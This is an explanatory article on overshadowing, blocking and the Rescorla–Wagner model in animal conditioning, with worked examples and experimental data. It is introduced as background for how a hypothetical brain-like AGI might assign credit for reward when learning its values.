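# Blocking, overshadowing and cue competition in animal conditioning, and what they predict about the values of a brain-like AGI

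## What are overshadowing and blocking, and how are they measured?

Cue competition is a group of effects in animal and human learning. When several signals, or cues, arrive together just before something important, such as food or an electric shock, the learner does not come to treat them all as equally good signals of it. For example, if a light, a noise and a smell all coincide with a meal, researchers want to know which of them the animal will afterwards take as a sign of food. The two most influential effects in this research are overshadowing and blocking. In *overshadowing*, the learner learns less about a cue because a more noticeable one accompanies it. In *blocking*, the learner learns less about a cue because the one accompanying it already predicted the outcome before the two appeared together. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov (1927) described overshadowing in dogs in *Conditioned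 Reflexes*, and the psychologist Leon Kamin (1967) described blocking in rats in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*. Other experimenters have since reported blocking in snails, honeybees, goldfish and people.

The same question arises for a machine that learns its values the way the brain is thought to. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, discusses *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence built on learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Its designers would have to write a *reward function*, the rule that decides when the system receives reward. In animals, evolution produced this function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. The system would learn two other parts. The *world-model* represents and predicts the system's surroundings and holds its concepts, and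 the *value function* estimates how good a situation, a plan or a thought is. A reward for helping someone might coincide with the concepts of helping, of being thanked and of that particular person. What the system later wants depends on which of these concepts gets credit for the reward.

### Conditioning, and the belief that timing is enough

A dog salivates when food touches its mouth, without having to learn to. Pavlov moved the opening of a salivary duct to the outside of the dog's cheek or chin, where he could measure the flow in drops. He then sounded a metronome and gave food immediately afterwards. After several pairings, the metronome alone made the dog salivate. In one demonstration, saliva began to flow after nine seconds and came to eleven drops within 45 seconds, while the dog turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips.

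The metronome is the *cue* (technically the conditioned stimulus, or CS) and the food is the *outcome* (the unconditioned stimulus, or US). Whatever the animal does when the cue comes on is the *response*. In Pavlovian conditioning, a cue comes to produce a response because an outcome has followed it. The food comes whether or not the dog salivates. Even the sight of food is a learned cue. Pavlov's colleague Zitovich raised puppies on milk alone, and they did not salivate at the sight of bread or meat until they had eaten these foods several times.

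Pavlov thought that whether a cue becomes a signal depends mostly on timing. He considered coincidence in time between cue and outcome the "first and most essential requisite", and added that the cue must begin first. Krestovnikov, working in the same laboratories, put acid in a dog's mouth and presented the smell of vanillin five to ten seconds later. After 427 such pairings, the smell still produced no response. When he reversed the order and used a different odour, 20 pairings were enough. Pavlov listed further conditions (the dog should be awake, healthy and undisturbed, and the cue neither too faint nor too alarming), and said that an experimenter who met them all would "infallibly" get a conditioned reflex.

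Later psychologists reduced this to a simpler rule. In *Cue Competition & Extinction Effects*, the textbook *Psychology of Learning* describes the older view that pairing a stimulus with an outcome is "necessary and sufficient" for making it a conditioned stimulus. Suppose an experimenter presents a *compound* (two or more cues together), such as a light and a noise that start and stop together and always precede the same shock. If timing were all that mattered, each cue should become a signal exactly as it would have done alone, regardless of what the other cue was or what the animal already knew about the other cue.

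### Overshadowing

Pavlov's laboratory had evidence against that consequence. Palladin touched a dog's skin and applied a cold stimulus of 0°C at the same time, then put acid in its mouth. Later, the touch produced saliva on its own but the cold did not. Zeliony paired food with a muffled tone and the light of three electric lamps, and only the tone was effective. Pavlov wrote that one member of a compound very commonly overshadowed the others "almost completely", however many times food or acid had followed the compound.

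Pavlov's group also tried pairs of sounds that differed mainly in loudness, because dogs might simply find sounds and touches easier to learn about than lights and temperatures. Zeliony trained a dog with a compound of a whistle and a tone that sounded equally loud to the human ear. Tested separately, each produced 19 drops of saliva in a minute. He then trained a second compound of the same whistle and a weaker tone. The whistle now produced seven drops in 30 seconds and the tone one. Pavlov concluded that relative strength determined which cue overshadowed the other, at least within one sense. He thought it natural to extend this explanation to cues from different senses, but said that this still needed testing, for instance with a very faint sound and a very bright light.

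Zeliony compared a weak tone with a strong whistle in the same dog, but a weak tone might produce little saliva however one trains it. Pavlov wrote that the ineffective cues could easily become powerful if the experimenter paired them with the outcome by themselves. Modern experiments therefore include that comparison, and *overshadowing* now means weaker responding to a cue trained in a compound than to the same cue trained alone, usually in a separate group of animals. The difference between the weak cue and its stronger partner is no longer part of the definition.

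Two more of Pavlov's observations concern the weaker cue. Palladin repeatedly presented the stronger cue alone without the outcome, while still following the compound with the outcome. The stronger cue stopped working on its own, but the compound worked as well as ever. Pavlov concluded that the weaker cue had been playing an important part all along, even though it had shown no effect when tested alone. He may be right, but the weaker cue could equally have gained its power during this phase, because the dog was still receiving the outcome after the compound. In a single experiment that Pavlov considered technically perfect, the dog first learned about each cue separately, and training the two together afterwards caused no overshadowing. He inferred that a strong cue stops a weak one from forming a connection with the outcome but does not affect an existing connection.

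Pavlov used the same dogs in one experiment after another. When Kamin looked at the available summaries of the Russian records, he found that in at least some of the overshadowing studies the dog had already learned about the stronger cue. In those cases, nobody can tell from the results whether the cue's strength or the earlier learning mattered. To separate the two, an experimenter has to deliberately train the animal on one cue first.

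### Blocking

The blocking design has two training stages. In the first, the experimenter pairs cue A with the outcome until the animal responds reliably to A. In the second, A and a new cue, X, appear together, and the same outcome follows. The experimenter then tests X alone. *Blocking* is weaker responding to X because A already predicted the outcome before the experimenter paired the two cues. The main difficulty is showing that A's earlier training caused the weak response, since it could have other causes. Experimenters use control groups to rule these out.

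| Design | Group | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing | Experimental | none | AX → outcome | X |
| Overshadowing | Cue-alone control | none | X → outcome | X |
| Blocking | Experimental | A → outcome | AX → outcome | X |
| Blocking | Overshadowing control | none | AX → outcome | X |
| Blocking | Reversed-order control | AX → outcome | A → outcome | X |
| Blocking | No-compound control | A → outcome | A → outcome | X |
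| Blocking | Different-cue control | B → outcome | AX → outcome | X |

The experimental group in the overshadowing design also serves as a control in the blocking design. Blocking experiments train X alongside A, so A may overshadow X whether or not A was trained earlier. If the blocking group were compared with animals trained on X alone, its weaker responding might be ordinary overshadowing. Animals that receive AX from the start are also subject to any overshadowing by A, but they have no earlier training with A, so the remaining difference between the two groups comes from stage 1.

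With this control, blocking is hard to detect if A is much more noticeable than X, because the overshadowing group will barely respond to X either. Experimenters therefore prefer cues of roughly equal *salience*, or noticeability. Kamin, who used a noise and a light, thought that some such balance was probably necessary for each to block the other. He thought it was probably also necessary that training with one cue should not by itself change how fast rats learn about the other, and he checked that it did not.

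A second weakness of the overshadowing control is that its animals have received fewer outcomes by the time of the test. In Kamin's basic experiment, the blocking group had 16 pairings of cue A with shock and then eight pairings of the compound with shock, whereas the overshadowing group had only the eight. Rats that have had 24 shocks may learn differently from rats that have had eight. The reversed-order group deals with this because its rats get the same trials as the blocking group, with the two stages swapped. But at four trials a day, the training with A alone puts four days between the last compound trial and the test. Kamin reported in *“Attention-like” Processes in Classical Conditioning* that this delay by itself weakened responding to X. The delay makes the two groups' responding more similar, so any blocking found in this comparison is probably an underestimate. Other experimenters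 use the different-cue control, in which the animals receive their early outcomes after a third cue, B.

Animals in the no-compound group have never encountered X before the test, so they show how an animal responds to X when it has learned nothing about it. If the blocking group responds to X no more than the no-compound group does, blocking is complete, as far as that test can detect.

Blocking and overshadowing differ in their training history, so examples are easy to mislabel. *Psychology of Learning* describes work by Bernstein and Webster (1980) with cancer patients, who often develop an aversion to whatever they ate before chemotherapy made them sick. The patients ate breakfast and then ice cream with an unusual flavour before treatment. They later avoided the ice cream, and their aversion to it protected the breakfast foods. The textbook presents this as an application of blocking,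 but its description doesn't suggest that the ice cream had been paired with nausea beforehand. Without that first stage, the effect looks more like overshadowing by a distinctive flavour. It might become blocking over several rounds of chemotherapy, once the ice cream was an established predictor of nausea.

### Reading learning from behaviour

Experimenters can't see an association directly, so they infer it from what the animal does when the cue comes on. Which behaviour they measure depends on the outcome. Pavlov measured drops of saliva when the outcome was food or acid. For shock, Kamin used conditioned suppression, also called the conditioned emotional response, which William Estes and B. F. Skinner had introduced in 1941.

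A hungry rat first learns to press a bar for food, which arrives at unpredictable intervals averaging two and a half minutes. After five two-hour sessions it presses at a steady rate. The experimenter then adds a cue, typically three minutes of noise or light, and a half-second shock as the cue ends. The shock comes whatever the rat does, and the bar continues to pay out food throughout. As the rat learns that the cue signals shock, it presses less while the cue is on. The *suppression ratio* expresses the change as a number:

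suppression ratio = presses during the cue ÷ (presses during the cue + presses in the equal period just before it)

If a rat presses 40 times in the three minutes before the noise and ten times during it, the ratio is 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 0.20. A cue with no effect gives 40 ÷ 80, or 0.50, and a cue that stops pressing completely gives zero. Low numbers therefore mean strong learning, and a blocked cue should score close to 0.50.

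Dividing by the total lets experimenters compare fast and slow rats, since a rat that goes from 80 presses to 20 also scores 0.20. However, a shift in the baseline can still be mistaken for a change in learning. If the first rat had pressed only 20 times before the noise and still ten times during it, its ratio would have been 0.33. A new cue may also disturb the rat a little for reasons unrelated to shock, as Kamin's light did the first time it came on. This is another reason to test animals that have never encountered the cue.

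Experiments with food can instead measure an increase in behaviour. A light comes on for ten seconds, then a food pellet drops into a tray. A beam across the tray's opening detects each time the rat puts its head in. As the rat learns, it checks the tray while the light is on, before the pellet arrives. A common score is the number of entries during the light minus the number in an equal period before it, so a *higher* score means stronger learning. For example, a rat that makes nine entries during the light and two in the ten seconds before it scores seven.

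Experimenters usually test X without the outcome, because pairing the two again would teach the animal about X during the test. But each test presentation also teaches the animal that X can occur without the outcome. Kamin gave four test presentations and reported the first. A single test can also miss a small amount of learning, so he used a finer measure as well. He paired X alone with shock and checked whether rats that had already encountered X in a compound learned faster than rats that had not encountered it before.

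## What did Kamin and his contemporaries find?

Kamin started from the idea that a rat that had learned to fear a noise might attend so closely to it that it failed to notice a light coming on at the same moment, and would therefore learn nothing about the light. By 1967 he had tested more than 1,000 rats in over 100 groups at McMaster University in Canada, and had largely given up this idea. His two reports from that year were published in 1968 and 1969. He already knew of the effect by 1964, when he gave an account of it that Theodor (1965), a master's student at McMaster, later cited.

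### The basic result

Kamin used an 80-decibel noise and a light from a 7.5-watt bulb above the ceiling of an otherwise dark chamber. Each pairing ended in a one-milliampere shock. The table gives each group's median suppression ratio on the first test trial with the light alone.

| Group | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | noise → shock, 16 times | noise and light → shock, 8 times | 0.45 |
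| Overshadowing control | none | noise and light → shock, 8 times | 0.05 |
| Reversed-order control | noise and light → shock, 8 times | noise → shock, 16 times | 0.25 |
| No-compound control | noise → shock, 16 times | noise → shock, 8 times | 0.44 |

If a rat presses the bar 40 times in the three minutes before the light, a ratio of 0.05 means it presses about twice during the light, and a ratio of 0.45 means about 33 times. Eight pairings of light and shock therefore made untrained rats almost stop pressing during the light. Rats that already feared the noise had the same eight pairings but behaved like rats that had never encountered the light. The reversed-order rats feared the light more than the blocked rats did, despite the four-day delay before their test.

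Kamin then swapped the cues. Rats that first learned to fear the light showed no fear of a noise added later, so the effect did not depend on something peculiar to lights. Both cues were also strong enough to compete. Kamin trained many rats on the light and noise together from the start, and he never found one that failed to show some fear of each cue.

### What strengthens and weakens blocking

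The amount of blocking depended on how much the rat had learned about the noise beforehand. After four noise pairings instead of 16, the ratio to the light was 0.26, about halfway between the control and the fully blocked group. Eight pairings, by which time the rats had almost stopped pressing during the noise, were enough for complete blocking. Extra training with the compound did not undo the blocking. One group had 24 pairings of noise and light with shock, three times the usual number, and still scored 0.45. Kamin also got complete blocking with one-minute cues, with a stronger shock throughout, and with the *end* of a background noise as the first cue. He called blocking "robust, and easily reproducible", which later researchers have disputed.

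Earlier training mattered only if the rat still feared the noise when the light was introduced. Kamin gave one group four pairings of noise and shock, then 12 presentations of the noise without shock, which removed nearly all the fear. When he then trained these rats on the compound, they learned to fear the light about as well as the overshadowing controls. Another group had the same 12 noise presentations after compound training instead, and showed no fear of the light.

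Kamin found that louder noises blocked learning about the light more strongly. He trained separate groups with noises of 50, 60 and 80 decibels before adding the same light, and their ratios to the light were 0.21, 0.34 and 0.42. The louder noises may have drawn more attention away from the light, which would support the attention idea. But after 16 pairings the 50-decibel group still feared its noise less than the other groups did, and Kamin already knew that incomplete learning about the first cue weakens blocking. He concluded that it would be "foolhardy" to treat the result as evidence about perception.

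### Did the rats notice the light?

To find out, Kamin made the light a signal that no shock would come. After 16 pairings of noise and shock, he stopped the shocks and gave one group the noise and light together and another group the noise alone. Both groups had a suppression ratio of 0.02 at the end of training. On the second trial without shock, the ratio had risen to 0.31 in the group with the light but was still 0.02 in the other group. The rats with the light had learned in one trial that it meant safety. When Kamin later took the light away, their fear of the noise partly returned.

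These rats seemed to react to the light even before they could have learned what it meant, so Kamin looked at all 153 rats that had gone from 16 noise pairings to the compound. On the first compound trial, before the shock was due, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15. The ratio went up in 106 rats, down in 17 and stayed the same in 30. The rats had plainly noticed a change, and Kamin accepted that this refuted his original theory.

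Kamin tested whether blocked rats noticed the light at first, found that it predicted nothing new, and ignored it from then on. He used a finer measure, the speed of learning when he paired the light alone with shock. Over four such trials, blocked rats had a median ratio of 0.28, against 0.38 for rats that had never encountered the light, so the blocked rats had learned something about it. But rats that had received the compound only once also scored 0.28. All the detectable learning about the light had therefore come from the first of the blocked rats' eight compound trials.

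Two further experiments seemed to show that a familiar noise could keep rats from noticing a light. In one, shock followed the noise and light together but never the noise alone, so only the light signalled whether shock would come. Untrained rats learned this within 16 trials and scored 0.13 when tested with the light. Rats that had already had 16 pairings of noise and shock did not learn it in the same number of trials. They still feared the noise with or without the light, and did not fear the light by itself.

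In the other experiment, rats that already feared the noise had three minutes of light before each shock, with the noise sounding only in the last five seconds. They learned about the light more slowly than rats that heard no noise, and at almost exactly the same rate as rats whose light went off five seconds early. The noise made no difference if it sounded in the first five seconds instead, or if it sounded in the last five seconds but the rats had not already learned to fear it.

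### Surprise

Both results could also be explained if the rats saw the light but the shock no longer produced any learning. Kamin came to prefer this explanation after finding a way to remove the block. He trained rats with the noise and the usual one-milliampere shock, then raised the shock to four milliamperes when he added the light. These rats feared the light, with a ratio of 0.14. To check whether a strong shock was enough to overcome blocking, he gave another group four milliamperes from the beginning. Their ratio was 0.36, which did not differ reliably from the 0.45 of the original blocked group. The change in the shock had restored learning, an effect now known as *unblocking*.

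Kamin proposed that an outcome strengthens an association only if it surprises the animal. A surprising shock sets off some "mental work", perhaps a scan back through memory for whatever came just before it, and this connects the shock with the cues the animal finds. In a normal experiment the early shocks are surprising, so the animal learns. In a blocking experiment the noise already predicts the shock, so the animal does not search its memory and learns nothing about the light. The hypothesis also explains the learning on the first compound trial. The unfamiliar light had made the rats slightly less certain of the shock, as their higher ratios showed, so the shock still surprised them a little.

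Kamin admitted that part of this reasoning was circular. He inferred that the rats were surprised on the first compound trial from the same change in behaviour that surprise was supposed to explain. Surprise also has difficulty explaining the experiment in which only the light distinguished danger from safety. Each omitted shock should have weakened the rats' expectation of shock after the noise, and made the next shock after the compound more surprising. The rats should therefore have learned eventually that the light signalled shock, though 16 trials may have been too few.

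Kamin later tried to produce surprise more directly. He kept the original shock but added a second, unexpected one shortly after each compound trial, and the rats now learned about the light. In untrained rats, a second shock five seconds after the first did not speed up learning, so the pair did not seem to act as one stronger shock. Kamin could not tell whether the second shock made the rats review what had just happened, as he supposed, or made them more alert on the next trial. His hypothesis also left open what happens when an outcome is surprisingly small, which later experimenters tested.

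### Why a stronger cue overshadows a weaker one

Kamin thought that overshadowing might be blocking on a shorter timescale. When he trained rats with a light and an 80-decibel noise together from the start, they learned about both, with suppression ratios of 0.05 to the light and 0.25 to the noise after 16 trials. With a 50-decibel noise, the ratios after eight trials were 0.03 to the light but 0.42 to the noise. When he then paired the faint noise alone with shock, these rats learned no faster than rats that had never heard it. Rats can learn about a 50-decibel noise by itself, but slowly; a group trained with the light alone had almost stopped pressing by the fifth trial, before a group trained with the faint noise alone showed much fear. When the two are trained together, the light might therefore become a good predictor early on and block learning about the noise on the remaining trials.

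If so, the speed of learning should matter more than loudness or brightness. Kamin repeated the experiment with a four-milliampere shock, which makes rats learn quickly about any of these cues. Overshadowing disappeared, and the rats almost completely stopped pressing during both the light and the faint noise. Kamin took this as good evidence for his account, but it is weaker than it looks. A suppression ratio cannot go below zero, so if both cues produce nearly total suppression, the ratio may not show a real difference in what the rats have learned about them.

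In 1976, Nicholas Mackintosh reported that the relative salience of two cues decides which overshadows the other. This agrees with Kamin's results at the ordinary shock level, and with Pavlov's whistle and tones. Escobar and Miller (2004), in *A Review of the Empirical Laws of Basic Learning in Pavlovian Conditioning*, say that salience depends on size, movement, contrast and change as well as loudness or brightness, and that animals generally learn faster about more salient cues. Salience also affects responding during the test, so an animal may respond weakly to a faint cue because it learned less about the cue in training, because the cue produces less responding at test, or both.

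### Blocking in other species

Kamin used rats, but Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, cite demonstrations of blocking in pigeons, rabbits, snails and people, with outcomes and responses very different from his. In *Blocking in rats, humans and snails using a within-subjects design*, Prados Guzmán, Álvarez Díaz and colleagues (2013) compared blocked and control cues within each individual in all three species. Honeybees also show blocking when they search for food. Stahlman and Blaisdell (2009) describe an experiment by Cheng and Spetch in which bees first learned that a landmark marked the location of sugar, and then learned less about other landmarks added to the array.

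Sanderson and colleagues tested blocking in mice, for which there was little evidence. Mice learned that a light signalled a sucrose pellet, then received the light and a noise together. The light blocked learning about the noise after 200 trials of training with the light, but not after 80, even though by then the mice were checking the food tray during the light about as often as they ever would. When the mice were trained with the noise first and the light was added later, 80 trials were enough for blocking. Kamin had used whether his rats' behaviour had levelled off to judge how much they had learned. In these mice, learning about the light seems to have continued after the behaviour levelled off, so an experimenter who stopped training at that point could miss blocking.

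### Shocks without the cue

While Kamin was studying what accompanied the light, Robert Rescorla at Yale varied how often shocks came without a cue. In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Rescorla (1968) asked whether learning depends on the number of pairings or on *contingency*, meaning how much more likely the outcome is when the cue is present than when it is absent.

Rescorla's first experiment used three groups of eight rats. Each rat had five two-hour sessions, each containing 12 two-minute tones. The first group also received 12 shocks per session at random times. The tones filled a fifth of the session, so about 2.4 of these shocks fell during a tone by chance. For the second group, Rescorla cancelled every shock that would have come outside a tone. Both groups therefore averaged about 12 shocks during tones over the five sessions, but the first also had about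 48 in silence. The third group received only 2.4 shocks per session, again at random times, to match the second group's total.

Rescorla later played the tone while the rats were pressing a bar for food. The second group, which had been shocked only during the tone, pressed much less while it was on. Both random groups kept pressing almost as much as before. The first group's extra shocks had not changed how often tone and shock came together, but they had removed the effect of those pairings.

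A second experiment tested intermediate cases with 80 rats in ten groups. The chance of shock was 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or zero in any two minutes of tone, and the same or lower in any two minutes without it. For a given chance of shock during the tone, rats feared the tone less when shocks were more frequent without it. When the two chances were equal, they showed little or no fear of the tone, however frequent the shocks. One group had a 0.4 chance of shock at all times, while another had a 0.1 chance during the tone and none outside it. Over 60 tones, the first group would have had about 24 shocks during the tone and the second about six, yet the second group feared the tone considerably more.

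Rescorla suggested that pairings might build up fear while shocks in silence built up an opposing inhibition, and that the two happened to cancel when shock was equally likely with or without the tone. Cue competition could also explain the result. The chamber is a cue that is always present, so if shocks arrive in silence, the rat may learn that the chamber itself is dangerous. The tone then competes with a cue that already predicts shock. The model that Rescorla later developed with Allan Wagner works this way.

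The cancellation may not always be complete. *Pavlovian Conditioning and the Random Control Procedure* (Kremer, 1968), a thesis supervised by Kamin, reported pilot work in which rats learned to fear a cue under the random procedure. This casts doubt on the claim that equal chances of shock with and without the cue always produce no learning, but not on Rescorla's comparisons between groups.

### Relative validity

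Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price (1968) ran the experiment that isolates cue competition most cleanly. Cue X appeared on every trial, with cue A on half of the trials and cue B on the other half. In both groups of animals, the outcome (food in one version, shock in another) followed half of all trials. The groups differed only in how those outcomes were divided between the A and B trials.

| Group | AX followed by outcome | BX followed by outcome | X followed by outcome |
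|---|---|---|---|
| A and B informative | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| A and B uninformative | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In both groups, X occurred equally often, the outcome followed it equally often, and the outcome never occurred without it. Yet animals responded less to X in the first group, where A perfectly predicted the outcome and B its absence, than in the second, where neither A nor B predicted the outcome better than X did. In this *relative validity* effect, what an animal learns about a cue depends on how well the cue predicts the outcome compared with the cues around it. Unlike blocking, the effect needs no separate first stage, because the animal learns about all three cues together.

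### What the results ruled out

Pairing a cue with an outcome is not enough to produce learning. Kamin's blocked rats had up to 24 pairings of light and shock and showed no fear of the light. Escobar and Miller conclude that closeness in time is "in no sense of the word 'sufficient'" for learning, though it still matters, as Kamin's noise in the last five seconds before shock illustrates.

Contingency explains Rescorla's results better than the number of pairings does, but contingency calculated separately for each cue does not explain every difference between groups. In the relative validity experiment, X had the same contingency in both groups. Kamin's blocked and reversed-order rats also had the same trials overall, and hence the same contingency between light and shock, but they scored 0.45 and 0.25 respectively. Their scores differed because of the order of the trials, which totals over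 the whole experiment leave out.

The results therefore ruled out any rule that predicts what an animal learns about a cue solely from that cue's history with the outcome. A workable theory had to specify how the effect of each new pairing depends on the other cues present and what the animal has already learned about them. Twenty years later, Rescorla described conditioning as learning the relations among events, through which an animal comes to represent its environment.

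## How does the Rescorla–Wagner model divide credit among cues?

Kamin proposed that an outcome produces learning only if it surprises the animal, but he could not calculate how surprising a particular shock was or how much a rat should learn from it. Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, treated surprise as a subtraction. Their rule gives the change in a cue's associative strength on a single trial:

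ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- V is the cue's *associative strength*, a number for how strongly the cue predicts the outcome. ΔV is the change in V on this trial.
- λ (lambda) is the total strength that the outcome can support. A stronger shock has a larger λ, and on a trial without the outcome λ is zero.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.
- α (alpha) is the cue's salience and β (beta) is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. Both lie between 0 and 1.

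The rule updates the strength of each cue that is present and leaves absent cues unchanged. The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the outcome received and the outcome predicted. It is large when the cues predict little, and learning stops when it reaches zero. If the cues predict more than the animal receives, the error is negative and they lose strength.

Learning rules from the 1940s and 1950s also used an error, but they subtracted only the cue's own strength (V). Under such a rule, a rat that already feared a noise would learn about an added light as if the noise were not there, because the light's own strength starts at zero. The Rescorla–Wagner model instead subtracts the summed strength of all the cues on a trial (ΣV), which Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, calls a "slight, but critical change". The cues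 compete because they share one error, so whatever one cue already predicts reduces the error for all of them.

### Two new cues together

The examples below set λ and β to 1, so that a cue's α is its whole learning rate. Cue A is conspicuous, with an α of 0.3, and cue X is faint, with an α of 0.1. The experimenter presents them together from the start and always follows them with the outcome.

| Trial | Error | A afterwards | X afterwards | Sum |
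|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

A gains three times as much as X on every trial because the same error is multiplied by a salience of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for X. When the sum of their strengths reaches 1, A therefore has 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 and X has 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. Trained alone, X would have reached 0.65 after ten trials and eventually 1, and its shortfall is called overshadowing. A also falls short of the 1 it would have reached alone, so each cue overshadows the other to some extent.

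Kamin suspected that overshadowing was blocking on a shorter timescale, and in the model the two have the same cause. After one trial, X has a strength of 0.10 whether or not A was present. Overshadowing begins on the second trial, when the strength A gained on the first has reduced the error.

The model can also explain Kamin's finding that a stronger shock abolished overshadowing of a faint noise. Suppose the stronger shock supports a λ of 4. The faint cue then ends at 1 instead of 0.25, which is as strong as a cue trained alone with the ordinary shock. The faint cue would have reached 4 if trained alone with the stronger shock, but the suppression ratio is already close to zero at a strength of 1, so it could not show the difference.

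### One cue first

In a blocking experiment, A has p trials by itself before X joins it. Each of these trials removes a fraction α of the remaining error, where α is A's learning rate, so an error of (1 − α)^p is left when the compound begins. Animals in the overshadowing control go straight to the compound and start with an error of 1. From then on both groups have the same trials, and each trial shrinks the error by the same factor. After any number of compound trials, the blocked cue therefore has

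(1 − α)^p

times the strength of the control cue. With an α of 0.3, this fraction is 0.49 after two trials with A alone, 0.24 after four and 0.058 after eight.

The model fits much of what Kamin found. Giving the rats three times as many compound trials did not undo blocking, and in the model it could not, because the error is already close to zero. Blocking disappeared when Kamin presented the noise 12 times without shock before adding the light. In the model, four pairings bring the noise's associative strength to 0.76, and 12 trials with a λ of zero reduce it to 0.01, which leaves almost the whole error for the light. The model also accounts for unblocking, because a stronger shock raises λ above what the noise predicts.

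The model fits Kamin's numbers less well. He found about half the full blocking effect after four noise trials and complete blocking after eight. With a learning rate of 0.16, the model predicts that the added cue will gain half the control's strength after four noise trials, but still a quarter after eight. This mismatch may not matter much, because the model assumes that greater strength produces more responding but doesn't specify how much more. A suppression ratio halfway between those of two groups therefore need not mean half the strength.

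The model has a harder time explaining why Kamin's blocked rats learned a little about the light, all of it on the first compound trial. After 16 noise trials at a learning rate of 0.3, the model leaves an error of only 0.003 to drive learning about the light. Kamin's explanation was that the unfamiliar light made the rats less certain of the shock. The model cannot represent this, because a new cue has a strength of zero and does not change what the other cues predict.

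### When the cues predict too much

The rule also made a prediction that seemed odd at the time, called *overexpectation*: two cues can both lose strength even though the outcome follows them every time. If A and X are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the same outcome as before, the animal predicts 2 and receives 1, so the error is −1. On the first compound trial, A drops to 0.7 and X to 0.9. The losses continue in the same three-to-one ratio until A is at 0.25 and X at 0.75. A rule that subtracted only each cue's own strength would predict no change.

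Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) tested this in thirsty rats licking a water tube. The cues were ten-second noises, tones and clicks, and the outcome was a foot shock. All the rats had six pairings of A with shock, six of X with shock, and six presentations of a third cue, B, without shock. One group then had 18 pairings of A and X together with shock. The three control groups instead had 18 pairings of shock with B and X together, with X alone, or with B alone. The experimenters later turned X on while the rats were drinking and timed how long they took to complete five seconds of licking.

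Rats that had received A and X together feared X less than the rats in each control group. The A and X rats had experienced 24 pairings of X with shock, while the group later trained on B alone had experienced only six. The difference between these two groups became statistically reliable only after the researchers adjusted for each rat's general fear of the chamber. The group trained on B and X together strongly feared X, so moving from a compound to a single cue does not explain the loss of fear. Rats given 18 further pairings of X alone with shock also feared it strongly, so growing used to the shock does not explain the loss either. Several other laboratories have found overexpectation, though Blaisdell and colleagues cite one early experiment that did not.

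Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, found the effect with food in 32 mice. Cues A, X and B each signalled a sucrose pellet, while a fourth cue, Y, did not. The mice then had 27 trials with A and X together and 27 with B and Y together, each followed by one pellet. At first they checked the food tray more during A and X than during B and Y, as expected if they were adding two predictions. This difference disappeared over three sessions, and in the final test they responded less to A than to B.

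A negative error can also push a cue's strength below zero. If food follows A alone but not A together with a new cue, the new cue acquires a negative strength that cancels A's prediction. It becomes a *conditioned inhibitor*, a signal that the outcome will not come. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, explain that such a cue suppresses responding to other signals of the outcome and is slow to become a signal of it. The model explains Kamin's experiment in which a light meant safety in the same way. The noise starts at 1 and the light at 0, and the two are then presented together without shock. If they are equally salient, each loses 0.5, so together they predict no shock, but the noise alone still predicts 0.5. Kamin's rats did partly recover their fear of the noise when he took the light away.

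### The delta rule

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the same rule in engineering in 1960, as a way of adjusting simple adaptive networks. Engineers call it the Widrow–Hoff, delta or least-mean-squares rule. Rescorla and Wagner arrived at theirs almost independently, and using the total strength of all the cues made the two rules effectively identical (Milin, Tucker and Divjak, 2020, *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions*).

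The last name describes what the rule achieves. Take half the squared error on a trial, ½(λ − ΣV)². If the strength of a present cue rises slightly, this quantity falls at a rate equal to the error, λ − ΣV, while changing the strength of an absent cue has no effect. The quickest way to reduce the squared error is therefore to change each present cue's strength in proportion to the error and leave the absent cues unchanged. That is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with αβ as the step size. Over many trials with small steps, the strengths settle close to the values that minimize the average squared error.

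The two rules match exactly if β is the same with and without the outcome. If β is larger when the outcome occurs, the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives those trials more weight and settles on a prediction that is too high. Dawson, in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, shows that the Rescorla–Wagner model and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, are formally equivalent but can still predict different results for conditioning experiments because their algorithms differ.

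Knowing what the rule minimises, we can work out where learning ends without calculating every trial. In Rescorla's contingency experiments, the chamber was present all the time and the tone only some of the time. Predictions of shock are best when the chamber's strength equals the chance of shock in silence, and the combined strength of chamber and tone equals the chance of shock during the tone. The tone's own strength is then the difference between the two chances, which is the contingency. If the chance of shock is 0.4 at all times, the chamber ends with a strength of 0.4 and the tone with zero. If the chance is 0.1 during the tone and zero otherwise, the tone ends with 0.1. As predicted, Rescorla's rats feared the tone more in the second case.

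The rule is less successful at explaining relative validity, the finding that animals respond less to X when its companions, A and B, are informative. If the cues are equally salient and β is the same on every trial, X ends at about 0.33 whether or not A and B are informative, so the model predicts no effect. Doubling β on trials with the outcome leaves X at 0.33 when A and B are informative but raises it to 0.44 when they are not, which matches the animals' behaviour. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for conditioning models, accordingly lets the user enter separate values of β. But Sanderson and colleagues note that explaining how strongly animals respond to compounds requires the two values to be equal, so no single setting explains both results.

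### When training order matters

Several histories can precede the same compound training. With the saliences used above, they lead to these strengths:

| Before the compound | A at the end | X at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A alone, to full strength | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| X alone, to full strength | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A and X separately, each to full strength | 0.25 | 0.75 |

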